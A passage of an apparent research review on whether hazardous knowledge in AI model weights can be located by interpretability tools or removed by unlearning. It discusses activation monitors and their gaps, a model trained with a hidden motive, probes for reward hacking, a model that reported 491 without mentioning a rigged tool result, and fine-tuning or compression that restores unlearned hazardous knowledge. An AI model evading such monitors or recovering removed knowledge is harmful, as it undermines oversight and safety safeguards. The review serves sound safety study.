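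For most facts, the model needed several layers, often separated by layers it did not need. Most facts also had at least one backup route, usually longer and deeper in the network. Some layers on a route may only convert information into a usable form, so these results do not prove that every layer on the route stores part of the fact. But if someone blocked the usual route, the model might still give the answer by another.

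The two results are compatible, because an early neuron may identify the person and several later layers may then supply the details. Hochman and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing methods locate it. So the successful edits are good evidence that someone can change a fact at a certain layer, but they do little to show that the fact is kept there.

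### Skills with many uses

A skill is harder to locate than a fact because it has no single right answer to trace. Weapons-relevant ability draws on ordinary physics, chemistry, mathematics and programming. A model that can solve differential equations, find errors in a simulation program and estimate the properties of a metal can use those skills for weather forecasting, bridge design or weapons work. Part of its weapons-relevant ability therefore consists of general skills, and a reviewer could at best look for the specialised facts needed to apply them to weapons.

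Researchers call this entanglement. It would exist even if every feature had its own neuron, because the neurons for calculus would still serve every use of calculus. Superposition also causes unrelated subjects to interfere with one another, because they share neurons. A larger network might reduce that interference, but weapons work would still rely on the same calculus as other work.

A skill's origins can be spread across the training data as widely as the skill itself is spread across the weights. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined how models learn 15 points of English grammar. For each point, the researchers set aside every sentence that demonstrated it directly and identified, among the rest, the 60,000 that most influenced the model. They then retrained models without those 60,000. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of sentences at random, for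 all 15 points and all five models used as a reference.

Grammar is very different from engineering, but the result is useful because it concerns models trained on ordinary text. Sentences that never showed a rule still helped the models learn it. If technical skills develop in a similar way, removing every document about a sensitive application would leave much of the material that helps a model learn the skills involved.

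### Conclusions from harmless material

A model may also reach a conclusion that no training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still infer a dangerous fact from scattered hints after a developer deleted every explicit statement of it from the training data. They call this ability "inductive out-of-context reasoning", inductive because the model combines many examples, and out of context because none of those examples is in the prompt.

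In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or compass direction from a known place. The known places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away and the distances included some random error, so no single statement identified the city. When later asked to name the city, the models were right 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given a list of foods that included some from neighbouring countries, they assigned an average probability of 57% to the one typical of the hidden city.

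The experimenters did not let the models reason step by step before answering. They also put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which essentially failed at the task. The fine-tuned models had therefore most likely inferred which cities were meant during training, so that "City 50337 is Paris" was in the weights although nobody had written it down.

Four other tasks gave mixed results:

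- After training on inputs and outputs of simple functions, models could often write out the function, but they struggled with more complicated ones.
- After training on individual coin flips, models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias. Even so, those trained on a coin with an 80% bias consistently gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than those trained on a coin with a 70% bias. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.
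- After training on sums of hidden zeros and ones that showed only whether each total was odd or even, models gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%.
- When two unnamed functions produced the data, models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that mattered for safety, because those would need far more complex inferences. They had also built their training sets for the experiments, whereas real hints would be buried in irrelevant text. Both points were fair in 2024, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that were given to both. Both models are also several generations old now, so their failures don't establish a limit on what current models can infer.

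Later studies have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several other results. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure program code, and it then described its own code as insecure. In another, training a model to use 19th-century bird names led it to behave as if it were living in that century in other contexts too. None of these experiments involved a technical secret, and a conclusion about engineering would probably require much longer chains of inference.

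For a classification officer, the city experiment resembles classification by association, except that there is no pair of paragraphs to point to. The hints were spread across thousands of training examples, each harmless on its own, and the combined statement existed only in the weights.

A model can also combine facts while answering a question, by reasoning step by step. The weights may then contain only the unclassified facts and the general skill needed to connect them, so even a perfect search of the weights beforehand would not find the conclusion.

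## Can interpretability tools point to hazardous knowledge in the weights?

Interpretability tools can identify parts of a network that matter for a particular fact or topic, but none can yet give a reviewer a full list of what the weights contain. Classification review would need such a list, whereas researchers built these tools to explain how models behave and to catch bad behaviour.

To replace a classification reviewer's reading of a file, an interpretability tool would have to find all the hazardous knowledge, not just the examples somebody thought to ask about. It would also have to give two reviewers the same list even if they started with different arbitrary settings. Finally, the parts of the network it identified would have to cause the behaviour, because disabling parts that were merely active at the same time would leave the knowledge usable.

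### Locating a fact with causal tracing

The best-known way to look for a single fact is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and others introduced in 2022. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the Space Needle. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark's name and runs the prompt again, the probability falls to 0.001. In a third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores some of the activations saved from the first run, for example those for the last part of the name in a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the fact. Repeating this for every word and layer produces a map of which activations carry that information.

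The score for each place on the map is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If copying in one set of activations raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.46, that place would score about one half.

The map shows where information passes while the model answers a question, not necessarily which weights hold it. It is also imprecise, because researchers usually restore several layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example, five in most of the tests by Hase and colleagues). The researcher must also supply both the question and the right answer, so tracing, like the search for memorised passages, finds only what someone already knows to look for.

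Meng and colleagues used such maps to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, changes one block of weights in a single feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights in 28 layers, they chose layer 6, because tracing pointed on average to the early and middle layers. The edits worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers.

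Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly and tried to replace each with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried this at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where tracing located it.

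Tracing a fact to a layer did not predict how well editing that layer would work. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

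ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers' further tests, on three other editing methods and four variants of the task, are therefore important. In these tests, tracing never accounted for more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. One variant was erasure, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer instead of promoting a false one. Erasure is closer to what a reviewer would want, but tracing was no more useful there.

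They suggest that this happens because information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. If so, an edit may change the model's answer but leave much of the original information in place. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts fit this account. Even if a classification review could locate a secret in the weights, its location would be a poor guide to where to intervene.

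These results come from short English prompts about simple relations, in models of up to six billion weights, and might not hold for other kinds of knowledge. Hase and colleagues viewed tracing and editing as ways to study different questions, and did not conclude that the maps were wrong.

Later research supports the maps for a narrower purpose. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Du and others, which found that the places where a model stores facts stay largely the same when developers turn a raw model into an assistant. A map of the raw model might therefore still be roughly right for the released one. The studies the paper reviews also describe a common order in which information about the subject of a statement is strongest in the earlier layers, information about the answer comes in the early to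 middle layers, and the last word of the prompt becomes important after that. But a model presumably follows much the same order for facts of every kind, so knowing it would not help a reviewer separate weapons facts from geography.

### Listing features with a sparse autoencoder

Causal tracing starts from a known fact, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to list whatever the model represents. Such a list sounds much more like the index that a file of weights lacks.

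The autoencoder is a second, smaller network. Suppose one layer of the model produces a list x of 4,096 numbers for each word. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(Ax + a), with perhaps 131,000 entries, and then tries to rebuild the original from it as x̂ = Bf + b. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises having many entries of f active at once, and the engineer chooses the strength of that penalty, λ. Some newer versions, called TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero. Ideally, each entry of f stands for one feature, and the matching column of B gives that feature's direction in the model.

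In the earlier example, features for chess, gardening and cooking shared two neurons. An autoencoder with three entries could in principle learn the direction for each feature. It would then have an entry for gardening, even though neither neuron was specific to gardening.

Autoencoders find specific features in large commercial models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes features in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that respond to numbers ending in 91 and in 92. A classification reviewer would be looking for something equally precise.

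The features come without names, so somebody has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and work out what they have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls this infeasible by hand for millions of features, and describes software that uses a language model to write the explanations and other tests to score them. In practice, a reviewer would search these explanations, which can be wrong or too general. A feature described as "properties of metals" might be harmless, or it might be the one the reviewer is looking for. People also accept plausible explanations too easily, as the earlier experiment with randomly chosen directions showed.

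### What the list leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and what it misses may include the features a reviewer wants. Researchers measure this error by replacing a layer's real activations with the rebuilt ones and checking how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in the forum posts *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed in a reply, but said that prediction error is hard to convert well into computing power. The estimate is also more than two years old.

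Bushnaq's reasoning has held up better than the number. An autoencoder that captured only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features might still increase the average prediction error only slightly. Rare features seldom affect the prediction of ordinary text, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a good average score about whether the list of features includes a specialised technical subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise warn of "unpredictable coverage gaps".

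Repeatability is a separate problem. Before training, software fills the autoencoder with random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, which has nothing to do with the model under review. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that changing only the seed produced a different list of features. For autoencoders with 131,000 entries, trained on one feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, only 30% of the features (about 39,000) were common to different seeds.

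They saw the same thing in several layers of three models, with two sets of training text and several designs of autoencoder. The TopK design was less stable than the older one with the penalty term. They concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than an "exhaustive and universal list of features". Patrick Leask and others similarly argued in 2025 that autoencoders don't find one unique set of units. The engineer also has to choose the length of the list, and the training formula doesn't favour any particular length.

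The disagreement between seeds may be less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form when they trained a new autoencoder. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. Each feature that failed to reappear had little effect on its own, and most of these features responded to uncommon surface details of the wording.

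Even the unstable features reflected some real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders with different seeds can divide the same small group of dimensions in different ways. Similarly, two people asked to draw a pair of perpendicular axes on the same sheet of paper will probably draw them at different angles, but both pairs describe the same sheet. A reviewer might therefore do better to compare groups of features than single ones. It is hard to know whether weapons knowledge would fall among the stable or the unstable features, since it is rare in general text but is not a surface detail.

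In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, published negative results from using autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was shifting its main goal from "ambitious reverse-engineering", which aims for a full account of a network, to problems it could solve directly and measure. Researchers still rely on autoencoders to check other methods.

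### The case for reading neurons directly

Some researchers think the autoencoder is the problem and the network is fairly readable without it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, makes the most forceful case for this view and disputes much of the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and helped find the original example that persuaded many people that networks mix unrelated concepts, but now calls that example an error.

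A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each side counts as a "pole." In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used weaker tools on an older model.

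If this holds up, it would help with repeatability, because the neurons are part of the model and don't depend on anyone's random seed. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how far one looks into weak activations. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

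A readable neuron may also be too broad to help a reviewer. In the image models that Cammarata trained, smaller networks had neurons for coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. A model might likewise have an easily named neuron for a whole branch of engineering, only part of which is sensitive. Switching it off would also remove much harmless knowledge.

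### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A list of features does not show how the model uses them. To find out, researchers trace a computation through the network and draw it as a graph, where the points are features and the links estimate how strongly each feature influences the next. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's index of its interpretability papers, describes the method as tracing the steps a model takes when it responds to "a single prompt".

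Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these attribution graphs to explain an odd failure of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, so it had apparently worked out the answer before running the program. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the program's output, but the earlier result had a stronger influence on the final answer.

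A graph comes much closer to explaining the behaviour than a map of layers does, and a researcher can test it by changing a feature and seeing whether the answer changes. For one known question about weapons, a reviewer might use a graph to see which features the model combined to reach the answer, and might even find a conclusion that the model had assembled from facts that are harmless on their own.

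Each graph covers only one question, so a reviewer would need another for each rewording and for each question nobody had thought to ask. If an autoencoder lacked a feature, a graph built from its features would omit any step that used the missing one or show that step only as unexplained influence.

### Translating internal activity into words

Newer tools try to describe a model's activity in words that anyone can read. The Jacobian lens, for example, estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer affect what the model later writes, averages these estimates over a large amount of text, and uses the result to read out concepts the model is representing midway through a calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version that leaves out the noisier parts of the average and more reliably found the intermediate ideas used in a model's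 reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as they would preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

The natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two copies of the model under study. They trained one to describe an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model had been processing, so that they wouldn't start out with gibberish.

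They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average rebuilding error) / (total variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and reconstructing the activations perfectly would score 1. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20–40% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions corresponded to anything the model used. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they made this change large enough, the model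 stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the description reflected a real plan.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, when the model was processing a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Broad statements about the theme were more often true than details such as names and quotations, so the researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

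A classification reviewer usually needs the details more than the general theme. A topic in a classification guide may depend on an exact value or a particular combination of materials, while the theme can be found in any encyclopedia. If the tool's descriptions were reliable about a theme such as "nuclear engineering" but not about the details, the reviewer could use them to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the model had revealed anything classified. The part of the tool that writes descriptions is itself a copy of the model, so it might also add a detail from its own training rather than from the activation. If the original model had learned from classified documents, the tool's two copies would need classification review as well.

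An audit gives some idea of how well the tool works when the auditor does not know what to look for. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that caused dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using the tool identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the data that had planted it. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability methods. Auditors using the tool still failed at least 85% of the time, and a motive that affects many kinds of answer leaves more traces than a technical fact the model uses only when asked about it.

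The method also takes a lot of computation, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every word of a long conversation.

### What the tools are good for now

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards uses that don't require a complete account of the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), says the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has concentrated on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations while it runs.

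Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Someone who reads only the text may therefore miss more of the reasoning in such models. Monitors that inspect activations can already catch some problems that the text does not show, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

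A partial interpretability tool might also help with classification by detecting when a model is drawing on a sensitive subject, even if the tool cannot list everything the model has learned about it. The simplest such tool is a probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. An engineer chooses the numbers by fitting them to examples, some involving the subject and some not. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a better score. A laboratory could try the same with a weapons topic, and use the probe's result to stop an answer or send it to a person.

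A working probe still doesn't locate the knowledge. Atil and colleagues trained probes for toxic language in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the direction changed considerably between layers. The direction they examined in detail drew on a large number of its layer's dimensions. They argue that models handle toxicity differently from technical knowledge, but the example shows that a property can be easy to detect without being confined to a small part that an engineer could cut out.

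A probe's alarm may also be weak evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge. To respond to a question about Finnish inheritance tax, a model has to represent the subject, even if it has learned none of the rates. A probe trained to recognise the subject could therefore react the same way whether the model has learned the rates or will make them up. Someone would have to check the model's answers to tell the difference.

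None of these studies was designed to locate nuclear knowledge. The experiments on facts used landmarks and universities, and those on internal activity used rhymes, arithmetic and planted habits. Atil and colleagues came closest to weapons, with material on biosecurity and cybersecurity, but they aimed to remove it and did not produce a map that a reviewer could use.

### Detecting use and certifying a file

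A monitor examines activations, which exist only while a model is running. To examine a file of weights with most interpretability tools, a reviewer has to run the model, and the results depend on which inputs the reviewer chooses. If the hazardous knowledge becomes active only in response to an unusual question, a reviewer who never asks that question will miss it.

This matters less to someone operating a model than to someone deciding whether to release it. The operator controls the computer and sees every question as it arrives, so the monitor only has to react when the knowledge is used. The operator can also combine several imperfect methods, including some that don't look inside the model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds.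 Used with Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Anthropic uses it as one layer among several, so another layer may catch what it misses.

Someone who receives a copy of the weights can run them without any monitor, so a certificate for the file would have to cover every question that person might ask and any further training they might do. Monitoring is an easier task, but the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and where they fail.

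A positive finding is much more useful than a negative one. In a passage quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), Nanda was optimistic that interpretability could demonstrate hidden bad intentions, but added that "failure to do so tells us little". The same applies to a search for classified knowledge. If a tool led a reviewer to one clear piece of Restricted Data, the whole file would need protection, just as one Secret file made an entire archive Secret in the Lee case, and the reviewer would not have to find the rest. If the search found nothing, the reviewer would still have no basis for declaring the weights unclassified.

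## Can hazardous knowledge be removed without removing benign skill?

A reviewer sanitizes a document by marking the classified passages, removing them, and releasing the rest. The nearest equivalent for a trained model is unlearning, in which an engineer trains the weights further so that the model behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Unlearning is attractive when nobody can locate the unwanted knowledge in the weights, because the engineer supplies examples of that knowledge and the training software adjusts whichever weights affect the model's response to them.

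The best current methods can lower a model's score on hazardous questions almost to the level of random guessing, with a small average loss on other subjects. However, most of that loss is in related subjects, and further training has restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

### Forget set and retain set

Ideally, the unlearned model would match one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that such retraining costs too much for large models, so researchers usually have no retrained model to compare with. Their looser goal is for the model to lose the chosen content and keep everything else.

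The engineer prepares two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Training then looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises as it gets worse on the retain set. The engineer chooses λ, and a high value protects the model's other abilities but tends to leave more of the unwanted knowledge in place.

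Methods differ mainly in how they define the forget loss. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, due to appear at a conference in February 2027) sorts twelve methods into three families. The first pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. Its simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the correct next word becomes less probable. The second family disrupts the internal activations that the forget set produces. The third trains the model to decline, for example by answering "I don't know". A refusal is weak evidence of removal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls merely withholding an answer behavioural suppression, because the knowledge may still be recoverable.

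Choosing the forget set is difficult. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or ability may come from training records that nobody has identified, so a convenient forget set can miss some of its sources. In the experiment with hidden cities, no training document stated which city was which, so a forget set of documents that stated it would have been empty. A forget set also contains much harmless material. A research paper on a dangerous virus is largely ordinary English and biology, and Qiu and colleagues report that simple methods often damage general ability for this reason.

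### A test without nuclear questions

Most of the evidence comes from a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts checked each one. Despite its name, WMDP has no nuclear questions, so its scores don't directly measure knowledge of nuclear weapons, classified or public.

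WMDP measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly, even within its three subjects. Publishing questions about dangerous information would spread it, so the question writers asked about material that leads up to it, resembles it or forms a component of it. They dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive, and had the publication assessed against US export rules. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Because the questions fall between textbook science and the dangerous material, a removal method that succeeds on them has by design removed some knowledge that is not very dangerous in itself.

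The same team developed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an unlearning method that disrupts activations. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations in one layer that point in a fixed random direction, which later layers cannot use. For ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to the original ones. For biology, the hazardous text (the forget set) came from research papers, and the ordinary text (the retain set) came from Wikipedia.

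RMU worked well by the standards of 2024. On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, it lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%. The score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of dozens of academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. On the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, and MMLU from 72.6% to 70.6%. An older method in the comparison lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5% but reduced its MMLU score to 44.7%.

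Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the safety gain would justify the loss of general ability. They also warned that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### What the averages leave out

RMU lowered the average MMLU score only slightly, but scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets, dropped sharply. RMU preserved performance in college biology and college computer science. The average covers dozens of subjects, so large drops in two of them barely change it.

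Part of the trouble was the retain set, because general Wikipedia text does little to protect a model's knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues had collected specialised retain sets for biology and cybersecurity, but RMU worked better without them, because retain text too similar to the forget set can teach the model what it is supposed to lose. An engineer therefore has to choose between a distant retain set, which leaves neighbouring subjects unprotected, and a close one, which can work against the removal. For a weapons laboratory, those neighbouring subjects would include physics and engineering that its staff need every day.

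Many other methods do far more damage. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested nine methods on three recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. They counted a model as collapsed if its score on any of four general tests fell below half the original. When the target was cybersecurity, five of the nine methods made all three models collapse.

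A collapse can be easy to overlook from the MMLU score alone. One of those five methods, gradient difference, lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score only from 82.4% to 78.6%, but its score on school-level maths problems fell from 85.8% to zero. RMU again did much better when the target was biology. It reduced Qwen3.5's WMDP score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left its MMLU score unchanged at 82.4%.

Multiple-choice scores can also make removal look cleaner than it is. Fan and colleagues found that on Llama 3 8B, WMDP accuracy was 27% after RMU and 28% after another popular method, NPO (negative preference optimization). MMLU was 60% after RMU and 46% after NPO. When the models had to write out their answers, the original model gave the correct fact in 70% of them, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

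NPO's 2% overstates its success, because the model had partly lost the ability to write. In one example, it answered by repeating a meaningless fragment. RMU's 16% shows that a model can score only slightly above chance on a multiple-choice test and still state some of the facts when it writes its own answers.

Making removal harder to undo can further reduce benign skill. *SAUL* (2026) compares removal methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned to bring the model's WMDP score near 25%. The model scored 53.5% on MMLU after one method, but 41.4% after another designed to resist relearning.

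### Why neighbouring subjects suffer

Unlearning can unintentionally harm a model's knowledge of related subjects, because the model uses much of the same internal structure for them as for the material being removed. Researchers have treated this as a distinct problem for some time, and *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark designed around the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should retain.

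*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measured how much the activations for hazardous biology texts overlapped with those for the retain set in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It ranked directions by how much the hazardous-text activations varied along them. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in the retain-set activations. These directions represented very common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus", while the specialised content was in the weaker directions.

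Sondej and colleagues found that 33% to 41% of the change made by standard unlearning methods lay along those top 50 directions. When they later trained a model on the hazardous subject, 34% of the resulting change lay along them too. This overlap could explain both failures, because changes along shared directions damage knowledge of ordinary biology, and later training on similar material easily reverses them.

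In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) looked for the parts of a model that matter most for hazardous questions. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, swapped activations between the two, and measured how the answers changed. In Qwen3-8B, the most influential 20% of the model's modules accounted for about 58% of the total effect, and the top 40% for about 79%. The rest of the effect was spread thinly over the remaining modules, which they call a "distributed tail".

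This concentration can help an engineer limit the damage. When Das and Roy allowed changes to 1% of the weights, the average score across all three WMDP subjects fell from 62.1% to 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Allowing changes to 5% lowered the score by only another 2.4 points, and the model kept 91.8% of its general performance.

The full method, LOCUS, also tries to avoid changes along directions that general abilities depend on. It brought average accuracy to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent, an older method, at a similar level of forgetting. These results include chemistry, which Li and colleagues had left out. But random guessing would score 25%, and the model still had more than a third of its original advantage over that.

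### Knowledge that came back

A lower score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer uses it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as completely removed only if nothing in the weights depends on it. If a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, complete removal should leave the same weights, apart from random variation in training, as if the true year were 1949.

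The unlearning methods of 2024 fell far short of removing knowledge from the weights. Deeb and Roger made models unlearn groups of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. Accuracy on the other facts, which nobody could work out from the ones used in retraining, returned to at least 88% of the original model's. Most of the information had therefore remained in the weights.

They also found that unlearning looked more robust when the model had learned the facts in fine-tuning rather than in its original training. Classified documents would often enter through fine-tuning, so they might be easier to remove than the public knowledge in WMDP. The evidence for this is thin because the fine-tuned facts were randomly generated birthdays, which have none of a technical report's many connections to the model's existing knowledge.

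Removed knowledge can return without anybody trying to recover it. Jin and colleagues gave their unlearned models the ordinary fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and left the life-science material out of the training text. The biology score of the Qwen3.5 model treated with RMU still rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. The cybersecurity score recovered less, rising from 27.5% to 40.6%, compared with 57.6% originally.

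Training on the hazardous subject itself is a harder test of unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a small amount of this training raised the biology accuracy of a Zephyr-7B model treated with NPO, an unlearning method, from 26% to as much as 63%. That is a nearly complete recovery, since Zephyr scored 63.7% in Li and colleagues' tests before any unlearning. With an added protective method, accuracy after the same training was 36%.

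Compression may also bring knowledge back. Developers often save memory by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which takes four bits. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical unlearning methods change each weight by an amount 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding can erase the change. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, when a method had removed a meaningful amount of knowledge, the model regained a few percentage points of accuracy after compression. Compression did not reverse the effects of other methods, but at their usual settings those methods had removed hardly any knowledge.

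Fan and colleagues found that four-bit compression did not restore unlearned knowledge on WMDP. Accuracy stayed at 28% for NPO and went from 27% to 26% for RMU. On a test about the contents of books, however, compression raised the score of a model treated with NPO from 2.1 to 30.3. Compression can therefore undo unlearning, but how much it restores depends heavily on the method and the material, so a developer would have to test the compressed version separately.

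### What the newest methods improve

Sondej and colleagues based RepSelect, a method they published in June 2026, on their measurements of overlap. Before each change to the weights, RepSelect suppresses the part of the change that lies along the strongest directions, which leaves mostly the specialised ones. They tested it on three models with roughly 8 to 16 billion weights and five kinds of content, including WMDP biology and cybersecurity. After further training on similar material, the probability of the unwanted answers was still well below its original level, and the remaining drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original.

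These are the best results so far for lasting removal with little damage to other abilities, although the multiples somewhat overstate RepSelect's advantage. To compare all methods at the same level of damage, Sondej and colleagues stopped each one once it had changed the model's predictions on general text by a small fixed amount. RMU and NPO achieved very little on biology within that limit, so even a modest lasting effect would be many times larger than theirs. The biology test had only 95 held-out questions. MMLU is also the kind of average that hid RMU's damage to virology, though the retain set here came from the same subject area as the forget set, which should have better protected related knowledge.

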